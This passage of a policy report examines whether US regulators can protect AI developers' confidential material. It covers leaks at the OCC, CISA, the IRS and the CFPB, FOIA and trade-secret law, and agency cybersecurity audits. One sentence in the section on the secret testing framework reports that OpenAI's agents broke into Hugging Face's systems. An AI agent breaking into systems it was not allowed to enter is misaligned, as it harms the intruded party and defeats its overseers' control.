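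The agency still recommended two vaccines within weeks of the theft. But a regulator can't easily rebut doctored emails, because the most convincing reply is to publish the originals, which are confidential. An AI testing office whose staff debate a model's dangers by email could face the same problem if someone leaked a message edited to suggest that officials had suppressed a warning.

Facilities with dangerous chemicals used CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool to report their weaknesses and their plans for guarding against terrorists. AI developers might give a regulator similar descriptions of their own security. An intruder had access to the tool from January 23 to 26, 2024, through a flaw in a remote-access product made by Ivanti. On January 19, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in the same product.

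CISA (2024) found no evidence that the intruder had copied anything, but warned that the intruder might have had access to site security plans, assessments of facilities' vulnerabilities and information that facilities had submitted to vet their staff. CISA said the files were encrypted, which makes theft less likely but does not rule it out.

CISA wrote to the facilities on June 20, about five months after the intrusion. The incident had been public since March, when The Record first reported it, according to the site's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. CISA took two systems offline and advised account holders to change any password they had also used elsewhere, according to TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool*.

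The law behind the chemical programme had expired in July 2023. When the intruder broke in six months later, CISA could no longer legally demand these files but still kept them on a system that outsiders could reach.

### The Comptroller's email

An intruder broke into staff email at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) using a service account, which is an account that software uses to do routine jobs. This one had an administrator's power to open staff mailboxes. The OCC supervises about 1,000 banks, which hold 67% of the assets of all US banks, according to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026). The hack affected 103 officials, according to CyberScoop's *Treasury bureau notifies Congress that email hack was a 'major' cybersecurity incident*. SIFMA's *Data Security Reforms for Federal Financial Regulators (Joint Trades)* (2025), citing Bloomberg,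 estimates that the intruder probably had access to about 148,000 emails, starting in roughly May 2023.

Microsoft, which hosted the OCC's email, noticed the unusual activity and told the agency on February 11, 2025. The OCC disabled the account the next day. In its first public notice, on February 26, the OCC (2025) said that the incident involved a "limited number" of email accounts and that it saw no sign of any effect on the financial sector. On April 8, the OCC told Congress that it was a major incident involving highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Rodney Hood, the acting comptroller, said that "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" had contributed to it.

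*Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that some banks learned how serious the breach was from Bloomberg, not from their regulator, the OCC. The article's sources said that the material banks regularly send the OCC includes reports on their cyber defences and lists of weaknesses. It can also include the contents of National Security Letters, which are secret government demands for information that can reveal whom investigators are watching. In mid-April the OCC still had not told the banks what kinds of data the intruder had seen.

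A security executive told Bloomberg that criminals could use such emails to attack banks or extort money from them. Four trade groups complained to the Treasury at length about the breach that June, but they did not describe any attack of that kind. They cited the breach, alongside the Chinese intrusion into the Treasury, as evidence of attacks by foreign states, although the government had not said who was responsible when it announced the breach.

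### Banks cut back what they sent

JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sharing information with the OCC electronically, according to Robertson and colleagues. Bank of America did too, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Banking Dive. Examiners who worked inside the banks could still see what they needed, so supervision continued.

Citigroup carried on as before. Bloomberg noted that Citigroup was under closer supervision than its peers because of an earlier OCC order, which may have made it less willing to annoy the agency. A source told Banking Dive that Citigroup had never routinely sent such information by email, so it had less to stop.

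David Weber, a professor and former OCC lawyer, called the banks' move a "historic" defiance of their regulator and a breakdown of its authority to examine them. Carleton Goss, another former OCC lawyer, told Sagalow (2025) that the banks' position was not crazy, because they also owe confidentiality to other people. Banks could send paper or flash drives instead, but advisers said this would be less efficient.

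According to the trade groups' letter, banks felt entitled to disconnect because regulators expect them to monitor any outside organisation that handles their data and to limit the risk if it proves insecure. After the breach, the banks applied those procedures to the OCC. Some local examiners kept asking for sensitive files through the usual channels while headquarters was still investigating.

The groups also accused the agencies of a double standard. A bank has 36 hours to tell its regulator about a serious computer incident, but the OCC took weeks to give banks the important details. The groups asked the agencies to notify banks within 72 hours and to let banks keep the most sensitive data on their own systems, where examiners could come and read it.

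Banks have other reasons to want examiners to collect less. In the same letter, the groups complained that a typical examination brought about 100 requests for information beforehand and another 75 to 100 while it was under way, and that a quarter of them duplicated other agencies' requests. Banks had this complaint before they raised security, but the security argument is still a good one, because sending fewer duplicates leaves fewer copies for an intruder to steal.

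The banks got much of what they wanted in July 2026, about 17 months after the OCC discovered the breach. Under the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026), bank managers tell examiners which documents they consider highly sensitive, such as network diagrams and detailed results of simulated attacks. Examiners then consider reading the documents at the bank or accepting redacted versions. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026) quotes an American Bankers Association executive calling these steps "meaningful progress".

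The agencies also promised to notify banks of a breach within 72 hours, but the 72 hours begin only once an agency has reason to believe that a breach occurred and has identified the affected banks. In April 2025 the OCC was still reading the stolen emails to identify them, so the new promise might not have informed the banks much sooner. The statement gives banks no right they can enforce in court, and examiners may still take a copy if they decide they need one for their records.

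*Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), by the Wall Street trade association SIFMA, argues that firms should not give outsiders their most sensitive security information, including the results of red-team tests. It reports that some firms already decline to hand over certain files. It also lists AI models, their data sources and records of how firms checked them among the sensitive business data that regulators request.

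An AI developer that similarly held back red-team results would be withholding some of the evidence that an AI regulator most needs. Developers are also freer to refuse than banks, because they give CAISI or the NSA access to their models voluntarily, while the law requires banks to submit to examination. Even so, some banks cut back on the information they shared. A serious leak from either agency could therefore end some of the government's access to unreleased models within days, even if the stolen information did little damage.

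### Employees and contractors who took files

Charles Littlejohn stole tax records from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, while working there as a contractor. TIGTA (2025), the inspector general's office that oversees the IRS, dates the thefts to between August 2019 and August 2020. According to prosecutors, he used broad searches to hide what he was looking for and avoided the agency's controls on large downloads by uploading the records to a private website. He gave Donald Trump's tax information to the New York Times and records on thousands of the wealthiest Americans to ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation.

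Most of the victims were businesses. The IRS told Congress in February 2025 that it had notified 405,427 taxpayers, about 89% of them business entities, according to Fox Business' *Former IRS contractor who leaked Trump tax returns also spilled info*. That is roughly 361,000 businesses, although many may be partnerships or holding companies owned by the rich people Littlejohn was interested in. Their tax records would show income and ownership but seldom how a product works.

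The IRS took a long time to work out how much Littlejohn had taken. It first notified more than 70,000 companies and individuals, in letters that did not explain what information had leaked, according to Morgan Lewis' *IRS Issues Second Littlejohn Victim Notices but Questions Remain* (2024). The total later rose to nearly six times that number. In May 2025 the agency still had another 412 businesses and 22 individuals to notify, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS to Send Hundreds More Data Breach Letters to Taxpayers* (2025).

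A judge sentenced Littlejohn to five years in prison in January 2024. The IRS publicly apologised to Ken Griffin, a hedge fund founder who had sued over the leak, and in January 2026 the Treasury cancelled its contracts with Littlejohn's former employer, Booz Allen Hamilton. Littlejohn wanted to inform the public. Someone who thinks an AI company or the government is hiding a danger could have a similar motive. The threat of prison may not deter a person who expects to be caught.

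At the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, an examiner forwarded about 65 emails to a personal account between February 2022 and February 2023. The emails contained confidential information about 46 institutions and personal details of about 256,000 consumers. The bureau found out in February 2023, fired the examiner and said it had no evidence that the data had spread beyond that account.

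Accounts differ on whether the examiner deleted the emails. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau says former employee sent confidential info*, in The Record, reports officials saying that the examiner had not yet complied with an order to delete them and prove it. It also quotes a congressman's letter, according to which the bureau said the examiner had certified the deletion. Even if that certification was true, other copies could still exist.

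In *The CFPB Can Improve Its Safeguards for Protecting Confidential Supervisory Information* (2025), the bureau's inspector general investigated how this had happened. The examiner had files from examinations they were not working on, and several colleagues were not sure why. Staff often asked other teams for documents and usually shared them as email attachments. After the breach, one regional office wrote to the affected institutions, others telephoned, and managers decided that some institutions did not need to know.

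Banks and lenders noticed the contrast between the bureau's delay in notifying consumers and what it demands of them. Todd Zywicki, a law professor, said in American Banker's *CFPB still has not notified consumers about data breach* that it was hard to imagine the bureau accepting such a delay from a private company. The bureau agreed with all seven of the inspector general's recommendations but did not say when it would carry them out.

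The third case is an allegation by Daniel Berulis, who worked in IT at the National Labor Relations Board. In April 2025 he told Congress that about 10 gigabytes of data had left the board's network that March. The board rules on disputes between employers and unions, and its case files contain companies' confidential information and the names of witnesses and union organisers. Berulis said that staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had received very broad access shortly before. He also said that someone had switched off monitoring tools and that records of activity were missing.

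The board denied giving the team access, and a spokesman said it had investigated Berulis's concerns and found no breach. Berulis had seen a large outward flow of data but could not prove which files were in it. If the records are indeed missing, an investigator would lack the evidence needed to settle the question.

The White House reportedly asked for informal reports from CAISI's staff, which raises a similar problem for AI developers. Agreements about which staff may use a model will not help much if senior officials can order a testing office to let in another team.

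### Files published or uploaded by mistake

In September 2023 Microsoft's plans for new Xbox consoles and games appeared on a federal court's website. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was suing to stop Microsoft from buying the games company Activision Blizzard. The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, found that Microsoft had given the court a link to exhibits that still contained confidential information, and that the court had then posted them. Many people had wrongly assumed that the FTC leaked the files.

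The court took the files down within days, but journalists had already copied them. The files included a 2020 email in which Phil Spencer, the head of Microsoft's games business, discussed buying Nintendo. Spencer played down the harm, telling staff that much had changed since the documents were written.

The FTC accidentally revealed confidential business information in 2007, when it was trying to stop the supermarket chain Whole Foods from buying a rival. Its lawyers filed a court document with confidential passages blacked out on the screen, but anyone could copy the hidden text into another program and read it. The passages revealed plans to close stores and tactics for dealing with suppliers.

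Both cases show that when a regulator goes to court, more people handle a company's secrets, including opposing lawyers and court clerks. Microsoft's mistake is not evidence that the FTC is careless. The FTC has subpoenaed records from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a lawsuit could put some of those records into court files.

Small errors inside agencies rarely make the news. At the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the inspector general counted 16 lesser breaches of confidential information between January 2022 and April 2024 and judged almost half of them inadvertent. One employee included an outside email address in a confidential discussion. In a document request to one institution, a manager disclosed confidential information about another. The bureau had recorded the level of risk for only one of the 16 breaches.

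If an AI regulator made the second mistake, it would send one developer's secrets straight to a competitor without any hacking, and the competitor would immediately understand what it had received.

Officials can also expose files by uploading them to chatbots. In January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then the acting director of CISA, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025. The documents were unclassified but marked for official use only. CISA's automatic security alerts reportedly flagged the uploads in August, and officials reviewed whether the uploads had caused any harm, but the result is not public.

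CISA said that Gottumukkala had permission for a short trial with safeguards and last used ChatGPT in mid-July, which is hard to reconcile with alerts in August. Nobody has shown that the documents reached anyone outside OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT. But other staff at the Department of Homeland Security could not use ChatGPT at the time, so the control failed where a senior official had permission to bypass it. An official who pasted one developer's test report into another developer's chatbot would give the report to a rival.

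### Why nobody knows the leak rate

These cases cannot show how likely a regulator is to lose a particular secret, because they leave out the files that stayed safe. Estimating that likelihood would require knowing how many secrets agencies hold, how long they keep them and how many they lose. No published study appears to have made this estimate for US regulators.

The inspector general's count of breaches at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is one of the few that do not depend on news reports. There were 16 breaches in 28 months, or about one every seven or eight weeks. The inspector general did not say how many confidential files staff handled in that time, so the rate of mishandling is unknown. If each breach exposed one file, for example, the rate would be 1.6% if staff handled 1,000 files but 0.016% if they handled 100,000.

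Government-wide figures also don't show how many incidents exposed a company's secrets. Federal agencies reported 32,211 information security incidents in the 2023 financial year and classed 11 as major, but the total covers everything from lost equipment to serious intrusions.

Nobody knows what share of thefts agencies discover, so the real rate may be higher than the known one. Several of the thefts described here came to light partly because the thieves used what they took. Ieremenko's associates left a record of suspicious trades, the vaccine hackers posted files online, and Littlejohn's material appeared in the press. A foreign intelligence service that quietly read the same files would leave far fewer clues. The list therefore probably understates theft by foreign intelligence services, which is the kind that worries AI developers most.

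Leaks also come in clusters. The OCC may have gone years without losing a bank's secrets before one compromised account exposed nearly two years' worth of correspondence. An average leak rate across all its documents would overstate the leaks in most years and greatly understate them in the year of the breach. A developer would learn more from separate estimates of the chance of a break-in and the share of its files that a break-in would expose.

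A clean record is also weak evidence when it is short. CAISSI had completed more than 40 evaluations of models by May 2026, and nobody has publicly reported a leak from any of them. If each evaluation independently had a 7% chance of leaking, the chance of no leaks in 40 evaluations would be 0.93^40, or about 5%. The record therefore makes a leak rate much above 7% unlikely, provided that someone would have noticed and reported every leak. But an agency with a 5% chance of a leak in each evaluation would still have about a 13% chance of the same clean record, so the record isn't enough to distinguish that agency from one that almost never loses a secret.

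## Does the law keep the information confidential?

US law lets an agency refuse to publish most of what an AI developer gives it, and officials who leak the material can go to prison. The law offers much less protection against thieves who break in, and a developer whose secrets are stolen that way will probably get no compensation.

### What agencies may withhold

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets. It also covers commercial or financial information that the agency "obtained from a person" and that is privileged or confidential.

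For decades, most courts treated information that companies had to submit as confidential only if releasing it was likely to cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to collect such information in future. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much food-stamp money each shop received, and the court ruled 6–3 that the department could withhold the figures. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

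That suits AI developers, who routinely keep unreleased models and the details of their safeguards private. But the court did not decide whether information can be confidential without an assurance, so a developer is safer if it gets a written assurance before it sends anything.

Since 2016, FOIA has also let agencies withhold an exempt record only if they foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. The White House cyber office (ONCD) tells requesters in its replies that it has considered foreseeable harm, according to its *2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026). Lower courts have disagreed about what kind of harm justifies withholding a business secret under this standard. A developer could easily explain the harm from releasing a description of its safeguards, but would struggle to explain the harm from releasing last year's launch date.

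### Penalties for officials who disclose secrets

Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold a file but does not require it to. But the U.S. Code's *Trade Secrets Act* makes it a crime for a federal officer or employee to disclose a company's trade secrets, processes or operations in any way "not authorized by law". Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must lose their jobs.

The act covers a few other groups, such as private-sector staff on formal exchange programmes, but does not list ordinary contractors. Charles Littlejohn, the contractor who leaked tax records, got five years in prison because tax law has its own, heavier penalties. A contractor who leaked an AI test report might be charged with stealing trade secrets or government property, but probably not with violating this act.

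The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to demand reports from AI developers, has a separate confidentiality rule. Under section 705(d), in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, nobody may publish or disclose a company's information if the company asks for confidential treatment or the president considers the information confidential. Violators face a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The rule binds "any person", so it covers contractors.

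The one exception is that the president can lift the protection, without the company's consent, by determining that withholding the information is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". The rule covers only information that the government obtained under section 705, which presumably includes developers' answers to the Commerce Department's 2024 pilot survey but not what they volunteer to CAISI.

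Congress has to keep renewing the Defense Production Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gave September 30, 2026 as the expiry date for most of it. According to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, the administration was still invoking the act in October, which suggests that Congress extended it again.

### What happens to one report

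Suppose CAISSI tests an unreleased model and writes an unclassified 40-page report. Ten pages describe the model's safeguards, drawing on a document the developer supplied in confidence. Twenty pages give CAISSI's own test results. The last ten explain how its testers got the model to write working attack code.

Suppose a journalist asks CAISSI for the report under FOIA. A 1987 executive order generally requires CAISSI to notify the developer before releasing confidential commercial information and to consider its objections. If CAISSI decides to release the report anyway, the developer can sue to block the release, as the Supreme Court allowed in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979).

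Exemption 4 should protect the pages on safeguards. It is less certain to protect the test results, because CAISSI produced them itself and the exemption covers only information obtained from someone else. In 2010 a federal appeals court rejected the Federal Reserve's attempt to use Exemption 4 to withhold details of its emergency loans, because the Fed had not obtained those details from the borrowers. The developer could reply that the test results reveal properties of a model it supplied in confidence. CAISSI might instead cite Exemption 5, which protects internal deliberations, but that exemption is more likely to cover a draft than a final report.

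The attack instructions, the most dangerous pages, may have the weakest protection. FOIA has no general exemption for unclassified information that could help an attacker. The Navy tried to use an exemption for personnel rules to withhold maps of an explosives depot in Washington State, and the Supreme Court ruled against it in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). To withhold the pages, CAISSI would have to get them classified, show that it compiled them for law enforcement, or find another law that forbids their release.

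One law that might apply is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts information about cyber threats that companies share with the government from public disclosure. It does not obviously cover an attack that officials discovered themselves. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a stopgap measure kept the law's protections in place only until December 11, 2026, and that banks and utilities wanted Congress to extend them through 2035. If the protections lapsed, only information already shared would remain covered.

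Suppose a Senate committee then demands the report. FOIA gives agencies no right to withhold information from Congress. The Trade Secrets Act doesn't mention Congress, although the neighboring section on bank examiners explicitly allows disclosure to congressional committees. Courts have nevertheless let agencies give companies' secrets to committees. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), an appeals court refused to stop the Federal Trade Commission from sending a House subcommittee an oil company's estimates of its gas reserves.

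Courts presume that committees will handle such material responsibly, but courts can do little if a committee doesn't. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution and lawsuits over what they say in their legislative work. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. An AI developer would therefore have to persuade the committee to accept a private briefing or a redacted copy.

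CAISSI then sends a copy to the NSA. Federal law applies the same penalties for disclosure to the NSA's staff as to the staff who first collected the information. The developer's other protections may not carry over. For example, if CAISSI had agreed to limit the report to ten named readers, the developer would need to check that the agreement also bound the NSA. If a copy went to the UK AI Security Institute, the Trade Secrets Act would not apply to the British officials who read it.

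Finally, someone who says the model harmed them sues the developer and asks the court to order CAISI to produce the report. Neither a FOIA exemption nor the Trade Secrets Act defeats a court order. The judge can issue a protective order that lets only lawyers and expert witnesses read the report. But the public has a right to see many court records, so if either side files the report as evidence, the judge must decide separately whether to seal it. Microsoft's Xbox plans became public at this stage through a mistake in handling exhibits.

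The journalist would be less likely to get a report that the FTC had obtained by subpoena, because the FTC's statute exempts such material from FOIA. The statute does not let the FTC withhold the report from Congress, but the FTC must tell the company immediately if Congress requests it.

### State and European rules

California's SB 53 exempts three types of document from the state's public records law: reports of critical safety incidents, summaries of risk from internal use of models, and whistleblower reports. The Office of Emergency Services must protect the summaries from unauthorised access and limit access to staff with a specific need to know. It can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government without the developer's permission, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

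New York lawmakers based the amended RAISE Act closely on California's law, and the act treats incident reports as confidential in much the same way. The state's Freedom of Information Law also lets agencies withhold trade secrets, as well as business records whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position. This injury test is close to the federal one that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2019, so a developer that had to rely on it would need better evidence of harm under New York law than under federal law.

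Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires more of officials. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, and request only data strictly necessary for their work. They must also have "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" and delete the data when they no longer need it. CISA kept chemical plants' old security plans on an internet-facing system after its legal authority lapsed. A regulator that did the same would struggle to meet Article 78's standard.

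Article 78 does not define "adequate" or set a fine for an authority that fails to meet that standard. The EU's general law on access to documents is also less protective than Exemption 4 in one respect, because it allows the release of commercially sensitive documents if there is an overriding public interest. A US agency applying Exemption 4 does not have to weigh the public interest. A journalist could argue that a hidden danger in a widely used model meets the EU test.

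### When protection rests on a contract

Both Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act apply to information that a developer volunteers. Executive Order 14409 gives the developer no enforceable rights, so a developer in a voluntary scheme depends mainly on its agreement for anything beyond secrecy, such as where an agency stores a model, who may use it and when the agency must delete it.

An agency could close the gap over test results with a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract that federal laboratories often sign with companies. It lets the agency withhold the results of joint work for up to five years. This applies to results that the government produced itself, if they would have been confidential coming from the company.

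A company can also sue for damages if the government breaks one of these agreements. In 2008 the US Court of Federal Claims found that the Air Force had broken one with Spectrum Sciences & Software, a small company, by giving competitors the company's proprietary information about equipment for assembling munitions. Spectrum later won damages.

A confidentiality clause alone may not entitle an AI developer to damages if the government breaks it. In *Higbie v. United States* (2015), a State Department employee sued for damages, alleging that officials had broken a promise to keep mediation confidential. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because nothing in the agreement showed that the parties expected the government to pay for a breach. A developer should therefore insist that its agreement mention damages. The agreement should preferably also set an amount, because the value of a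 leaked training method would be very hard to prove.

Developers can negotiate such terms only while the scheme is voluntary. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) says Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace voluntary access with a compulsory NSA review backed by penalties. If the bill passed, developers would need Congress to write the storage and deletion rules into the law.

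### After a leak

Discipline is the simplest remedy, because an agency can fire an employee or withdraw a security clearance without proving a crime. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, fired the examiner who forwarded confidential emails. Discipline may deter other employees, but it doesn't make the developer's information secret again.

To convict someone under the Trade Secrets Act, prosecutors must prove that the defendant was a federal officer or employee and disclosed confidential information, according to the Department of Justice's archived guide *Protection Of Government Property*. A federal appeals court added in 1989 that the defendant must have known the information was confidential. An official who accidentally sends a report to the wrong address is therefore unlikely to go to prison.

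A company can sometimes sue when an official mistakenly discloses its confidential information. The Food and Drug Administration posted on its website confidential details of how Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals made a thyroid drug. In 2005 an appeals court let the company's claim for misuse of trade secrets go ahead, reasoning that officials have no discretion to disclose what the law forbids them to disclose.

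It would be harder to sue after a hack, because the government is generally immune from claims over policy choices, and its lawyers would probably argue that decisions about security budgets and equipment count as policy choices. Victims of the Office of Personnel Management hack received a $63 million settlement, but their main claim against the government rested on the Privacy Act, which protects individuals and not companies.

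Developers might also argue that the government has taken their property. Monsanto made this argument after a change in the law let the Environmental Protection Agency disclose some of its pesticide data and use the data to assess rivals' products. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret can be property, so the Constitution may require the government to pay for taking it. But Monsanto's claim depended on when it had submitted the data:

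- Before October 1972, the law on pesticides made no promise of confidentiality, so Monsanto had no claim. The court said that the Trade Secrets Act "is not a guarantee of confidentiality".
- From October 1972 to September 1978, the law explicitly promised to protect data that a company had marked as a trade secret. Disclosing that data, or using it for a rival's benefit, could be a taking.
- After September 1978, the law told companies how the agency might use and disclose their data. Monsanto knew the terms and submitted the data anyway, so it had no claim.

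An AI developer would therefore have the best claim if a statute had promised secrecy when the developer submitted its information, and a weak one if it had joined a scheme whose rules allowed officials to share the results. Even a strong claim would win the developer money, not an order to stop the disclosure. A claim would also be of little use if a hacker stole the information, because the Constitution requires the government to pay only for what the government itself takes.

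None of these remedies is likely to deter a foreign intelligence service. US agencies can't fire its officers, who have signed no contract with the developer. People who steal trade secrets for a foreign government face up to 15 years in prison under the Economic Espionage Act, but the Chinese hackers charged in March 2025 were still at large when prosecutors announced the case. Foreign governments also have broad immunity from lawsuits in US courts. In 2017 an appeals court dismissed a claim against Ethiopia by a man who said it had put spyware on his home computer in Maryland.

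The law may still deter an American official whom a foreign intelligence service tries to recruit, because the official could be fired and arrested.

A developer's lawyers can get a file marked confidential, exempt and proprietary. This gives officials good grounds to refuse a journalist's request for it, but does not make it any harder to steal. The banks' correspondence at the Comptroller's office and the chemical plants' security plans at CISA were both confidential by law when intruders got into the systems that held them.

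### The complaint that too much is secret

Many critics think the government keeps too much about AI testing confidential. Their main example is the unpublished framework for testing models under Executive Order 14409.

On August 7, 2026, the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, asked four agencies for the framework, the names of the participants and the scheme's legal basis. It sued on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress cannot oversee a scheme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that companies left out cannot find out why. The group says it is not seeking classified information or the benchmarks. It also cites an unnamed White House official who indicated on August 3 that the framework was unclassified, but said the White House would not necessarily broadcast it.

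The complaint also raises a safety concern. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company and outside researchers published detailed accounts within about six weeks. But people working to prevent another such incident still cannot tell whether the government tests models for the behaviour that caused it.

The group's request has some support across party lines. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations, from the progressive Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, sent President Trump a letter in September. They say that showing the rules only to the largest companies puts smaller developers at a disadvantage. They accept that officials may have good reasons to withhold some passages, so the two sides disagree about how much to withhold. Another critic, Conner (2026), asks in *The Many Open Questions About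 the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The government's first response was quick but revealed very little. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reports that it sent 132 pages of records in September. The two sides then narrowed the request to four categories of record. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House cyber office refused on October 30 to release anything in those categories, despite a September agreement.

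The office listed 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and said it could not release even part of any of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list:

- The framework itself, seven pages dated July 31. The office cited national security (Exemption 1), the 2015 law on sharing cyber information (Exemption 3) and internal deliberations or legal advice (Exemption 5).
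- A seven-page draft of the executive order, withheld under Exemption 5.
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming the "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release. The office cited Exemptions 1 and 3, and also Exemption 4, because it had drawn the names from companies' confidential customer lists.

The office's case is strongest for the messages. Customer lists are ordinary business secrets, and a public list of everyone with early access to a powerful model would help a hacker find the partner with the weakest security.

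The government's case for withholding the whole framework looks weaker. Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified documents, so using it would conflict with the official's remark in August unless officials classified the framework later or the official was wrong. Exemption 5 covers communications within the government, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that it did not cover papers exchanged with outsiders who were pursuing their own interests. The White House showed the framework to companies with an obvious interest in its terms. Exemption 5 also does not normally protect a policy that officials have finished and started to apply. The 2015 law protects information that companies share about cyber threats, and rules that the government wrote for itself do not seem to fit that description.

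The office might have better arguments that it has not made public. A judge can read the documents privately and order the office to release only some of the passages. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the refusal as of early November.

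## How well defended are the agencies, and are the developers any better?

The leading developers probably protect their secrets better than the ordinary civilian networks that receive their reports, but probably less well than the government's classified systems. The evidence is uneven. Auditors publish many of the weaknesses they find at civilian agencies, while most information about developers' security comes from the developers themselves, and governments say little about classified networks.

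### The rules for civilian and classified systems

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires each federal agency to run a security programme covering its information and computers, including any that a contractor runs for it. The agency rates each system low, moderate or high by how much harm a security failure would do. It then chooses protections, called controls, from a catalogue kept by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent institute. The starting set has 149 controls for a low system, 287 for a moderate one and 370 for a high one.

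The rating mainly reflects harm to the agency's own work and assets and to individuals. A leak of a training method could cost its developer a fortune without disrupting the agency much, so an official could reasonably rate the system that holds the method as moderate. A developer that expects the strictest controls should ask what rating the system has.

Several bodies oversee the agencies' security. Each year an inspector general (a department's independent watchdog) or an outside auditor evaluates the department's security programme against a common set of measures. *FY 2025 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB) and the inspectors general's council (CIGIE), sets out the latest measures. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress. CISA can issue binding directives, for example ordering civilian agencies to fix a flaw within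 weeks because hackers are already using it.

National security systems have separate rules, which the NSA's director oversees. OMB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025) does not apply to these systems, though it encourages agencies to draw on it for them. Audits of these systems are mostly secret, so a developer whose model goes to the NSA has to trust the agency's security with less evidence.

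### What auditors have found

GAO has made about 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations to agencies since 2010. Inspectors general judged the security programmes of 18 of 23 large agencies ineffective in 2021 and 15 of 23 in 2022, according to FEDweek. Some agencies and inspectors general complained that the measures did not always reflect how good a programme was.

Agencies reported 9.9% more security incidents in the 2023 financial year than in the previous one (Livesay, 2024, *OMB details increase in agency cyber incidents in fiscal 2023 FISMA report*). They may have suffered more incidents or noticed more of them.

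GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) audited eight cloud systems at four agencies, not including Commerce, and found that only three fully followed three key security practices. Some agencies received monitoring reports from their cloud suppliers but did not always review them. The sample was too small to represent the whole government.

In November 2026 GAO made 40 recommendations on "zero trust", a way of designing networks to verify every request for access, even from inside the network. GAO's *Information Security* page lists four for the Commerce Department. One is to record how far its most valuable systems have progressed toward zero trust, and another is to follow more fully the steps recommended by NIST, which is part of the department. All 40 were still open the day after publication, which is expected so soon.

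In January 2026 the State Department's chief information officer had 95 open recommendations, 71 of them too sensitive to publish, according to GAO (2026). One of the public ones is to meet all the government's requirements for keeping activity logs. Good logs let the department catch the theft of its email in 2023.

### The Commerce Department and its standards institute

The Commerce Department has received more information from AI developers than most agencies have, and its inspector general (Commerce OIG) has called cybersecurity the department's top management challenge. Commerce OIG's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2025) scores the department from 1 to 5 on five tasks, with 4 and 5 marking the most mature programmes. In both 2023 and 2024 the department scored 2 for identifying risks, protecting systems, detecting attacks and responding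 to them, and 3 for recovering afterwards. It had not put many controls in place across its hundreds of systems. Its security monitoring data was often missing or wrong, and its leaders did not make every bureau install a required security tool.

A score of 2 means that an organisation has written its policies down but does not follow them consistently. A developer can learn little from that score about what an intruder could do. The inspector general tested what an intruder could do at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control office that once planned to collect reports from AI developers. Commerce OIG's *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2025) describes a simulated attack on three of the bureau's networks, in which the testers started inside, as if they had already broken in or worked there.

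On the first network, staff noticed nothing, even when the testers installed malicious software and tried to set off alarms. None of the computers the testers reviewed there had the security software needed to detect their activity. The bureau had wrongly assumed that the department was providing this protection.

The other two networks had the software, but staff did not use it to look for intruders who hadn't set off an alarm. They discovered the attack only after about nine days, when the testers deliberately did something conspicuous. Staff then blocked one of the testers' internet addresses on one network but not on the other two. They also disabled accounts the testers were using, but the testers' connection stayed active.

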